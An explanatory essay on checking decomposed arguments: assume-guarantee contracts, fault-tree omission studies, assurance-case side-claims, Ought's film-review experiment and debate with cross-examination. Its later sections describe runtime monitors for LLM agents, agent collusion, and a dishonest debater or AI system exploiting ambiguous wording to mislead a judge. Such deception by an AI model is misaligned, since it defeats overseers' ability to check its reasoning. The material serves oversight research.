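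Suppose next that the script won't finish until the old application releases the tables, and the application won't release them until the script finishes. Each part's contract says that it will eventually do its job if the other does. The composition formula guarantees that both will do their jobs only on the assumption that at least one of them eventually does. Nothing in the system ensures this, so the update never happens, although the company loses no data.

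Refinement helps when the company changes a part. A new script that tolerates writes during the migration and keeps the same guarantee refines the old contract, so the rest of the argument still holds. A faster script that needs 700 GB of free space does not refine the contract, even if it copies the records perfectly.

### The cost of finding assumptions

I wrote the assumptions in the table with the likely failures in mind. In real systems, finding such assumptions is the hard part. *You Assume, We Guarantee* (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani) reports that assume-guarantee reasoning offered no "instant solutions" on large problems, and that success depended critically on building suitable abstractions of the components.

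Cobleigh and colleagues automated the search for an assumption with a learning algorithm called L\*. The algorithm generates an assumption and refines it using a model checker, a program that explores all the states a system can reach. The model checker first tests whether *M*₁ satisfies the property under the assumption. If not, the assumption is too weak, and L\* uses the failing run to strengthen it. If so, the model checker tests whether *M*₂ satisfies the assumption. When *M*₂ fails, the method replays the failing run on *M*₁. If *M*₁ violates the property on this run, the system has a real fault. Otherwise, the assumption was too strong, and L\* weakens it.

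In the channel example, the first proposal was that Output never outputs anything but may acknowledge at any time. The model checker found a run in which Input accepted an item, sent it, received an acknowledgement and accepted a second item, with no output in between. The second proposal required an output before the acknowledgement, and both premises passed.

Cobleigh and colleagues then changed Output so it could accept several sends before producing an output. This version failed the second premise, but Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement, so the failure could not occur in practice. After two more rounds, L\* produced an assumption weak enough for the new Output to satisfy.

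The method always ends with a correct verdict if it does not run out of memory. If the smallest automaton for the weakest sufficient assumption has *n* states, L\* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals. Cobleigh and colleagues also tried it on a model of control software for an experimental Mars rover, checking how two components took turns with a shared variable. It found that the property did not hold:

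| | Checking both components together | Learning an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Most states explored in one check | 3,630 | 464 |
| Time | 0.5 seconds | 8.6 seconds |

The learned assumption had only five states, but the method took about 16 times as long as the direct check. Cobleigh and colleagues argue that the savings in memory outweigh the extra time, because checks of large systems usually fail for lack of memory. This is plausible, but one small example that the direct check handled in half a second can't establish it.

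*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) gives part of this work to language models. AI agents judge what the code is meant to do, treating each function's contract as an assume-guarantee obligation, and a model checker tests the result on runs up to a fixed length. When the checker finds a failure that could not happen in the real program, the system revises the contracts and passes the changes between functions that call each other. The paper reports confirmed defects in heavily tested code, including bugs in real device drivers that a check of the whole program could not reach. Its principle is that "agents propose, solvers verify", so an agent's poor proposal does not by itself count as a proof.

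### Contracts for AI agents

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to AI agents themselves, specifically to the sequence of tools an agent calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

A monitor evaluates the contract while the agent runs and returns a verdict of idle, active or fail. The contract is active as long as neither its assumption nor its guarantee has been irreversibly violated. A refund above the limit breaks a safety guarantee at once. But if the guarantee is a liveness property, such as the agent eventually responding to every request with no deadline, the monitor can never return fail, because the response could always come later.

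*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) builds modules out of smaller modules and reuses their guarantees, so an engineer doesn't have to repeat the smaller modules' proofs. If a payment provider changes its access policy, the engineer can trace which contracts depend on the old policy. The engineer still has to check that the modules are compatible each time they combine them in a new way.

*CONTINUITY* (2026) gives conditions under which the security controls on a pipeline's components combine into a guarantee for the whole pipeline. Each guarantee that a component requires must come from the start of the pipeline or from a valid earlier component, which rules out circular dependencies. A component may gain new permissions only through a separately authenticated grant, not merely by receiving a request from another component.

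These methods do not yet form a general theory. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a general framework for verifying a multi-agent system by verifying its parts. It points to failures such as collusion and misplaced trust, which arise between agents and cannot be explained by the properties of any single agent. It also describes contracts for agents with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge. One response is to make the contracts probabilistic, as the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) advocates.

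A more basic objection is that a program cannot check assumptions written in ordinary language. The formulas for refinement and composition compare sets of runs, so they need an exact definition of which runs each assumption allows. A program can compare a refund with a limit because both are numbers. *CONTINUITY* requires checks only for "deterministic" assumptions and postconditions, which leaves out much of what people would want to assume about a research summary or a policy recommendation.

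Suppose the migration assumes that nobody changes the old tables, and the operations team guarantees that "the shop is in maintenance mode" while it runs. An engineer might accept that guarantee as sufficient, but a nightly billing job may keep writing to the tables. Someone has to judge whether the guarantee implies the assumption. That judgment is a local check like any other, and the mathematics of contracts does not make it more reliable.

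Even so, writing the assumption down gives the auditor a specific question to ask. Benveniste and colleagues report that industrial partners in SPEEDS, a European project on contract theory, found that contracts substantially improved their requirements. They attribute much of the benefit to making hidden assumptions explicit, which reveals conflicts before integration. This benefit does not depend on a formal proof. The evidence for it is the partners' own assessment, not a controlled comparison.

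Engineers can also enforce some assumptions mechanically instead of describing them in prose. If the database locks the old tables during the migration, the billing job cannot write to them, and nobody has to interpret "maintenance mode". Engineers cannot enforce an assumption like "the report covers every serious risk" this way.

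## How can every step pass when the decomposition leaves something out?

When a decomposition leaves out something that matters, every step can pass only if an auditor makes a mistake. The children can all be true while the conclusion is false, so the step with the omission is invalid.

A decomposition can easily leave something out. In the software-update tree, "this software update is safe to release" rests on three children: the tests pass, no data can be lost, and speed is unchanged. None of them concerns security. Suppose the new version lets customers open each other's invoices by changing a number in the web address. All three children could still be true, but the update would be unsafe.

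To reject this step, an auditor has to think of security unprompted. Other invalid steps are easier to catch. When someone argues that an archive is an exact copy because it has the right number of records, the auditor can find the flaw by thinking about what the argument says.

An auditor who passes the step has often supplied an extra premise without noticing. This premise is the *coverage claim*, the statement that a node's children together include everything that matters to its answer. For the software update, it might read:

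> If the update is unsafe in any way, at least one of the three children is false.

With this premise added, the step is valid. Harth's model of explanations includes a coverage claim like this at every step, but most trees do not record it, so nobody is assigned to check it. A tree with 121 steps may depend on 121 unrecorded coverage claims.

A single example, such as the exposed invoices, refutes a coverage claim. Confirming such a claim is much harder because the auditor has to rule out every other way the update could do harm.

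### Four kinds of omission

Security is a *missing subquestion*, a whole topic that no child addresses. To notice that it is missing, an auditor has to know what tends to go wrong with software, and a database specialist may not.

A *case split* divides a question into cases, and it fails if the children don't cover every case. Suppose someone supports "speed is unchanged" with one child for small accounts and another for large ones. If "small" means fewer than 1,000 records and "large" means more than 10,000, nobody has measured the accounts in between, even though the two labels sound as if they cover everything. An auditor can find this gap by comparing the two definitions, without knowing anything about databases.

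A *hidden premise* is something unstated that has to be true for a child to support its parent. "The tests pass" supports the release only if the company tested the version it is about to release. If an engineer changed one line after the tests finished, the child is still true, but of the earlier version. AI systems often leave premises out too. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), hidden premises made up 44.4% of the issues AI judges raised.

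The last kind of omission is an *interaction* between parts that are harmless on their own. Suppose the update adds a button for permanently deleting a customer's records. The tests pass because the records disappear from the new database. But the company also keeps the old tables for 30 days, as it promised, so records that customers think are permanently deleted can still exist for up to a month.

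Interactions have caused serious accidents. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. The plant had several systems so that one could fail safely, but their electrical cables ran close together. The paper also cites early failures of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

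The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. The hidden premise about versions would look like a missing subquestion if someone turned it into a fourth child. The distinction is still useful because different remedies catch different omissions.

### The fault-tree experiment

A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people allow for what such a tree leaves out, using one for a car that fails to start. The full version had six main branches, covering the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a category called "all other problems".

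One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a version with three branches removed. The researchers asked everyone to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many each category caused. They also told the students that the main categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

Students who allowed fully for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it. Slovic and colleagues report these averages, along with those from a repeat of the experiment with professional car mechanics:

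| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the pruned tree | "Other" after full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The full-adjustment figure is the "other" share plus the removed branches' shares, as estimated by people who saw the full tree. In the first row, this is 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8. The students put most of the missing share into the branches they could still see. For example, their estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%.

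Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That may be a little harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved about 16%. The difference is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one. The mechanics also still left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

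A second study replicated the students' results and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely to fail to start, whatever the reason. If this carries over to other risks, leaving out a danger may make the whole system seem safer.

Later researchers tried to explain the effect. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** people fail to think of causes that the tree does not list.
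- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure which category a cause belongs to, so they may count an omitted cause under a listed branch.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included the important branches.

Researchers varied how credible a fault tree's cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could think of. They concluded that availability, or how easily causes come to mind, is a broad threat to the use of fault trees. So warning auditors not to trust the tree's author would not help them think of what is missing.

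In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but even they did not adjust fully.

Estimating shares of car trouble is different from making a local check. The participants had a line for "all other problems", which most auditors do not have, but nobody had asked the participants to look for gaps. The closest evidence on local checks also suggests that people miss omissions. Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine claim trees they wrongly accepted.

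### How safety engineers state the coverage claim

An *assurance case* is an evaluation tree that developers write to show that a system is safe or reliable. They break the main claim into subclaims until each one rests on evidence. In current practice, the subclaims often support the parent claim without guaranteeing it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that developers should make each step valid where possible and acknowledge the gap where that seems impossible.

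In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the claim that a test process is sound rests on three subclaims: the test procedure is sound, the tested software is the actual software, and the "oracle" (the method for deciding whether each test's outcome was correct) is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby then add a *side-claim* that failures of these three conditions are the only threats to the test process. The side-claim is a coverage claim, and it needs its own evidence, such as a systematic search for other threats.

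For steps that go through a list of components or hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for evidence that the list is complete and that the claim *distributes* over it, meaning that if the claim is true of every item, it is true of the whole. A claim can fail to distribute when items interact. A company could list every feature of its update and show that each one protects customers' privacy on its own, even though the deletion button and the 30-day tables together do not.

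Early in a project, developers may not have the evidence for a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder that reads "something missing here" and leaving it unsupported as a reminder. Developers can also give each claim an exaggerated confidence score, such as 95% for a well-supported claim and 1% for a placeholder. If the claims are independent, the confidence in a valid step's conclusion is the product of their scores. Three well-supported claims give 0.95³ ≈ 86%, but adding a placeholder reduces this to less than 1%, so developers can see where to work next.

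Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend developing the reasons for a decomposition separately, as a theory that experts can review once and reuse in many cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to an argument about the misuse of an advanced AI model for cyberattacks. One decomposition in the argument has the side-claim "These 3 sub-claims only", and the justification for that claim refers to an outside theory. The paper suggests that industry committees might standardize some of these theories. This seems most promising in fields with a long record of accidents to learn from, which frontier AI does not yet have.

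Writers may leave side-claims out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains how side-claims justify a decomposition, but says its own outlines often omit them "for conciseness". It adds that a real application would need to spell them out and justify them.

Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found a significant number of fallacies that followed common patterns. Researchers in this field warn about omission of key evidence, among other errors. In a later paper with the same title, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues proposed a classification of such fallacies and argued that removing them is essential. Three safety cases are too few to estimate how common omissions are in the industry.

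### Complete refinements and obstacles

Software engineers face the same problem when they break a goal for a system into subgoals. In the approach to goal modelling developed by the computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde, a *refinement* of a goal *G* into subgoals *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ is complete if the subgoals guarantee *G* when combined with *D*, a set of known facts about the system's surroundings:

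*G*₁, …, *G*ₙ, *D* ⊨ *G*

(The symbol ⊨ means that whenever everything on the left is true, so is the statement on the right.)

Some refinements are complete for purely logical reasons. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) gives the example of showing that one event always precedes another. A shop can show that payment precedes delivery by showing that payment precedes packing and packing precedes delivery, because the conclusion follows from the meaning of "precedes". The paper calls an assurance case "supported" if every refinement is sound and every piece of evidence is adequate for its claim, which matches the conditions on steps and leaves given earlier.

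When logic alone does not settle the matter, an engineer can look for *obstacles*. An obstacle *O* is a condition that would defeat the goal:

*O*, *D* ⊨ ¬*G*

Suppose the goal is that no customer can open another customer's invoice. The engineer begins with the opposite, that some customer can, and works backwards to how this might happen. One obstacle is that the website does not check who is asking for an invoice. This defeats the goal given the fact that invoice numbers run in sequence, which makes them easy to guess. A set of obstacles is complete if ruling out all of them guarantees the goal:

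¬*O*₁, …, ¬*O*ₘ, *D* ⊨ *G*

Starting from a failure prompts different ideas than starting from a goal. However, the proof of completeness depends on *D* being correct. If *D* says that customers can reach invoices only through the website, but a delivery partner can also look them up for its own customers, the engineer may prove that the set is complete while one route remains open. Obstacle analysis also needs a goal to start from, so if nobody has written down a goal about security, the method will not produce any obstacles to it.

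### Adding the coverage claim to the tree

The simplest remedy is to add the coverage claim as a child, so that somebody has to support it and an auditor can sample it like any other answer. This is especially useful for case splits, because an auditor who has to confirm that "small" and "large" cover every account will look up the definitions.

An audit is less reliable for missing subquestions because the auditor still has to think of what is missing, such as security. Participants in the fault-tree experiment gave "all other problems" too little weight even though that category was printed in front of them. A coverage claim also often rests on another list, such as hardware faults, software faults and human errors, which needs its own coverage claim. This regress ends only when definitions settle which cases exist or when someone accepts other evidence, such as a long accident record.

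A decomposition can also leave out interactions between components. "We have listed every component" may be true even if two of the components interfere with each other, so the added child has to be the claim that the listed answers are jointly sufficient for the parent.

Writing a premise down also does not make it true. Gupta and colleagues studied a system that rewrites a model's answer as a series of steps and has AI judges accept or reject each one. When a judge rejects a step, the system can sometimes record an additional premise, which should be a standard convention in the field, and accept the answer on that condition. The researchers tried this on 100 graduate-level science questions, running each one three times:

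| How the system accepted the answer | Accepted answers | Matched the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Without an added premise | 54 | 96.3% |
| With an added premise | 51 | 78.4% |

The difference between the two rows suggests that a reader should treat an answer with added premises more cautiously, but it does not measure the effect of adding a premise, because the rows cover different sets of answers. Some of the premises were harmless, such as a choice of units. Another narrowed a physics question to quantum field theories. An auditor who accepts such a premise may accept a valid argument for an answer to a different question.

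### Comparing independent decompositions

Two people or AI models can also decompose the same question without seeing each other's work. Any topic that only one of them includes is a possible omission from the other. The pruned fault trees show why this helps, since each lacked three branches but together they contained all six.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many items both have missed. Suppose one team lists ten risks, another lists eight, and six appear on both. The second team found six of the first team's ten risks, which suggests it finds about 60% of all risks. If its eight risks are 60% of the total, there are about 13 in all. The two lists together contain 12, so about one is probably missing.

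This estimate assumes that the second team is as likely to find a risk the first team missed as one the first team found. Usually, obvious risks appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so the estimate is too low. In an extreme case, two copies of the same AI model may produce nearly identical lists, and the estimated number of missing risks would then be close to zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose having a different team write a *countercase*, an argument that the main claim is false. This team needs only one strong objection to succeed. But if the countercase is entirely independent, its structure may be so different that many of its objections are irrelevant to the original argument. They therefore suggest starting from a transformed version of the original case, which makes the objections more relevant but risks carrying over the original's omissions. When they wrote, they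 had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are in practice.

Comparing decompositions can still miss a hidden premise that everyone takes for granted. It can also miss an interaction between a part found only in one tree and a part found only in the other, unless someone merges the trees and examines the combination.

### Testing the outcome at the root

A company can also test the root claim directly, for example by releasing the update to a small group of customers first. Of the three remedies, only this one can reveal an omission nobody has thought of. If two parts interfere with each other during the trial, the failure is visible even if neither part appears in the tree.

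How much a successful trial shows depends on whether it would also have succeeded if the update were unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a standard measure of this. If *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim, the weight of the evidence is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*))

P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | ¬*c*) is the probability if the claim is false. The measure is close to 1 when the evidence is strong and 0 when the evidence is equally likely either way.

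Suppose the only possible fault is one that spoils one order in 10,000 at random, and the trial covers 3,000 orders. The trial is certain to go smoothly without the fault, but it also goes smoothly 74% of the time with it, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. The weight of a smooth trial is therefore only (1 − 0.74) / (1 + 0.74) ≈ 0.15. With 30,000 orders, the weight rises to about 0.90.

A longer trial does not help with a fault that the trial conditions never trigger. If no customer tries changing the number in the web address, a smooth trial is equally likely whether or not the invoices are exposed, so it provides no evidence either way. Similarly, a trial in June provides no evidence about a fault that appears only in the year-end accounts.

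The company also has to decide what to measure. If it monitors only crashes, lost orders and response times, it could miss the exposed invoices even if a customer finds them, because reading someone else's invoice does not affect any of those figures.

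## What does an auditor miss by seeing only one node?

An auditor who reads only one node can reach the wrong verdict even when that node's children cover everything that matters, because text elsewhere may change what the evidence shows or what the words mean.

In 2020, Ought published an early experiment on how well people judge arguments when each judge sees only one step. The arguments were about film reviews, which the judges did not see.

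### Judging film reviews one step at a time

For each argument, an expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. One claim was that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert then built a tree with the claim at the root, subclaims beneath it and short quotations from the review beneath each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, could add rebuttals, but only as other quotations.

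Some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was given the quotations. The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The full trees had 207 steps, about four each, and at least four people judged each step. For comparison, Ought also showed people the root claim alone and a shorter version of each tree, in which quotations supported the root claim directly. People made 2,722 judgments across the three versions.

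A tree failed if any step failed. To judge a step from several estimates, Ought compared a chosen percentile of the estimates with a threshold. For example, if four judges gave 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail at a threshold of 50%.

Without an argument, the judges could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of 51 claims (two of these trees later dropped out of the analysis). Any success with the trees therefore came from the arguments, not from what the judges already knew about films.

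With the full trees, the best settings accepted 11 claims, ten of them true. *Precision*, the share of accepted claims that are true, was 0.91. *Recall*, the share of true claims that the method accepts, was 0.42. However, Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with a precision above 0.80. The same procedure produced a perfect precision of 1.0 for judges who had seen no argument, because it accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Other settings gave different results for the full trees:

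| Percentile of the estimates | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (fitted afterwards) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Accepting all 49 trees unread would give a precision of 0.49, so 0.60 is only a small improvement.

The settings matter so much because judges of the same step often gave very different estimates. Most steps had an average estimate above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false, so a rule based on averages would accept many bad steps. The fitted rule avoids this by using almost the lowest estimate for each step. But each full tree received about 32 judgments, and a single very low one could make the rule reject the tree, which helps explain why it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought suspects the instructions were not clear enough, and found that many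 steps still required judges to weigh fine points of phrasing.

The study has other weaknesses. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the trees, and they looked for claims that suited a tree of this size. The shorter trees did almost as well under their own fitted settings, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, although some judges of the full trees had more text to read. The experiment therefore does not show that the extra level of decomposition helped.

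### When the rest of the text reverses the verdict

Many of the false claims had a supporting quotation that looked convincing only on its own. Ought describes the pattern with a formula, in which *S* is the claim, *q* is the quotation and *t* is the whole review:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6

P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A judge who sees only the quotation is right to think the claim more than 60% likely, but someone who has also read the rest of the review would put it below 10%. The odds fall from better than 3 to 2 in favor to worse than 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review must be at least 13.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

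One tree contained the claim that a film was about "high-school activists". It quoted a review that called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". "Kids" and "brats" could refer to teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The review mentions, for example, that one is a college graduate. The second expert knew this but had only 200 characters for a rebuttal, and the clues were hard to condense into a short quotation.

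Whoever builds a tree also chooses its quotations, so someone defending a false claim can search the review for the words that seem to support it best out of context. Judges should therefore trust a selected quotation less than one picked at random.

Missing context can also make a true claim look weak. One review praised a film by describing the small humiliations its main character endures. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. At the 25th-percentile setting, the judges rejected 12 true claims, and ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of these rejections.

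More context would not have prevented every mistake in the experiment. In another tree, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The relevant subclaim said only that the reviewer was excited that *the film* was spreading. The reviewer actually valued the film's artistic view of history. The judges missed the gap between the two claims, although they could have found it by comparing the two sentences in front of them.

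### When a sentence changes its meaning between nodes

Like the word "complete" in the archive example, an ambiguous answer can let every local check pass even though no auditor has misjudged a step. In the software-update example, suppose the AI system supports "the migration copies every table" with two children:

- The script has a command to copy each of the 40 tables.
- Every command finished without an error.

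The auditor of this step takes the answer loosely, to mean only that each old table has a counterpart, and passes the step because that follows from the children. A second auditor, checking the step from this answer to "no data can be lost", reads the answer strictly and passes that step too. But the new database cuts notes off at 255 characters, so the company loses data.

If both auditors had used the same reading, one of them would have found the problem:

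| Reading of "copies every table" | Step from the script to this answer | Step from this answer to "no data can be lost" |
|---|---|---|
| Each old table has a counterpart | Pass | Fail |
| Every record arrives intact | Fail | Pass |

Each auditor chose the reading that made the step work, which is normally a fair way to read someone else's argument. Nobody checked whether the first reading implies the second, because the tree uses the same sentence for both.

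A dishonest system could use such sentences on purpose. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which two people debated physics puzzles before a judge who knew less physics. In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning supported the step being challenged.

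The judge could not rule against every debater who used an ambiguous phrase. With only 250 characters to make an argument, often about unfamiliar concepts, even honest debaters were bound to be ambiguous.

### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

One remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines *s*′ as an acceptable rewrite of a sentence *s* in context *c* if a reader can interpret *s*′ with no context, and *s*′ is true in the same circumstances as *s* was in *c*. For example, the rewrite of "their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" names the Croatian national football team and the World Cup.

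If someone had asked whether Croatia had ever won the World Cup, the original sentence would also have implied that it had not. Choi and colleagues deliberately exclude such implications from their definition. A rewrite can therefore meet the definition and still lose the point of the sentence, for example in a film review, where the critic may convey approval without stating it.

Of the 11,290 Wikipedia sentences in Choi and colleagues' training set, 31% already stood alone, 60% could stand alone after edits and 9% were too difficult. But the team chose sentences that were likely to be easy, after a pilot study found that news and literary writing were much harder. Their definition of standing alone also assumes that the time and place of reading stay the same, so one rewrite about the World Cup keeps the phrase "thus far". An auditor who reads it after the next World Cup may misunderstand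 it.

A rewrite can also add too much. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose that a claim should identify exactly what it is about while adding as little as possible. "Ann Jansson won a medal" needs the words "the Swedish footballer", or a checker may confirm it from a document about someone else with that name. If the claim also includes her date of birth, fewer documents will support all of it.

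Gunjal and Durrett measured how rewriting short claims affects verification, using 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share their names with others. A program compared each claim with documents about all the people of that name, and its verdict counted as correct only if it also relied on the right person's document. Accuracy was 68.7% for the original claims and between 73.4% and 76.2% after rewriting, depending on the method. However, of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, the program caught only 22.4% before rewriting and at most 38.8% afterwards.

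Extra detail can also hide where an error lies. A system might expand "the album was released in 2018" to "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but not that the album is a compilation, the checker rejects the whole sentence, and a reader may conclude that the year is wrong. In a controlled test, Gunjal and Durrett found that between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims had this kind of problem after rewriting. Their method looks only for ambiguous names, so it would not help with "every table".

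It is hard to tell in advance how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about his podcast remarks on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and call the claim false. They therefore treat missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. To test a claim, they write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions and compare the results.

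By this test, about 80% of the claims from Claimify, the paper's own extraction method, were satisfactory. With one of the two search engines, adding context changed the verdict for 11.5% of claims. For another 7.9%, both the short claim and the full version passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. This could happen with "Miller has been described as an architect", which leaves out that Miller was the architect of an immigration policy. A checker might confirm the short claim with a page about a Miller who designs buildings.

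Claimify also puts inferred context in square brackets, so a reader can see what the original sentence did not say. If a sentence has several readings and the surrounding text does not settle which is right, Claimify labels it "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it. A later system, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), also stops when more than one reasonable meaning remains. An auditor would know from such a refusal where to ask for clarification. But Metropolitansky and Larson look for only two kinds of ambiguity: unclear references, such as "they", and grammar that allows two interpretations. "The migration copies every table" has neither, because the doubt is about what counts as copying.

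Another option is to keep the context separate from the core claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a sentence about France's population as a short statement, "France has a population of 64.5 million", with labels for the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. A checker can then mark the year as wrong without rejecting the number. Liu and colleagues also found that an earlier method, which writes the context into the claim, sometimes added information not in the source.

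Even so, checking short claims whole gave the best results. When Liu and colleagues gave language models both the claim and the relevant evidence, whole-claim checking had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.2 out of 100 with one model and 87.6 with another, while TriQua scored 85.9 and 83.5. One reason, also seen in Ought's film reviews, is that a single rejected part can cause the system to reject the whole claim. The comparison favored whole-claim checking because the models did not have to search for evidence, and splitting a claim might make that search easier.

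Rewriting a claim in an evaluation tree helps only if both the parent and the subtree use the new wording. The company could replace "the migration copies every table" with "every record in the old database appears unchanged in the new one". The two child claims about the script would then clearly be insufficient to establish it. If the AI system writes the new sentence, somebody still has to check that it commits the system to what the parent requires.

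### Letting the auditor see more

The auditor can open the text around a claim instead of rewriting the claim. Ought reports that quoting perhaps 300 characters would have been enough to correct some of the misleading claims. In other cases, the clues were spread over the whole review, which might be 5,000 characters long.

Showing every judge the whole review would defeat the purpose of splitting up the work. With about four steps per tree, the judges would read some 21,000 characters between them, while one person could read the review once and judge the root claim directly. Letting auditors open context when they need it makes more sense. In the debates run by Barnes and colleagues, the judge decides mainly on the final round but may read earlier rounds to understand its claims.

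In the "every table" case, one extra level is enough. An auditor who sees the two children about the script, the answer above them and the conclusion drawn from that answer can ask whether one reading works for both steps. The "high-school activists" case is harder because the quotations contain no sign that anything is missing, so an auditor who finds "kids" and "brats" clear has no reason to open the review.

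### Asking what the answer meant

*Cross-examination* makes a debater who gave an ambiguous answer explain it. But a debater who knows which step is under attack can choose the interpretation that makes that step hold up. Barnes and colleagues therefore propose questioning a copy of the debater from the time of the original statement. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that this copy does not know which branch of the argument is now disputed.

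In the software example, an opponent could ask the copy whether "copies every table" means that every record arrives unchanged. If the copy answers yes, the opponent challenges the step from the script, because the script does not establish this. If it answers no, the opponent challenges the step to "no data can be lost".

The copy might also answer inconsistently. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater can ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If each answer were a random yes or no, the chance of getting the same one ten times would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so the opponent could almost always show the judge two conflicting answers.

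Ambiguity is harder to remove when an exact description is too long for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that runs for 2ⁿ steps. A dishonest debater claims a false final result and gives only rough descriptions of the computer's memory at the start, middle and end. Of the exact memory states that fit the middle description, many may follow from the start and many others may lead to the end, but none does both. The opponent knows the argument is wrong but cannot tell which half to challenge.

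With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater from the start of the debate about any bit of memory. If the copy's answers are consistent, they commit the debater to one exact state in the middle of the computation, and at least one half must then contain an error. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, a larger class whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Barnes and Christiano point out that the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

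Nobody can save a copy of a person, so experiments with human debaters need a substitute. Whenever an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters can go back to the original statement, settle what that statement meant and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. Alternatively, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement can answer, which encourages debaters to leave clear notes about what they mean.

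A dishonest debater can also avoid committing to anything, for example by replying that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hope the opponent could then quote the evasion and argue that the debater may not rely on the claim, but they suspect some mix of evasion and inconsistency could still succeed. They also expect problems in training AI systems this way. A dishonest system would benefit from giving answers that its own copies can predict but its opponent cannot. This is difficult when the opponent is also a copy. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but give no measured comparison with debates without it.

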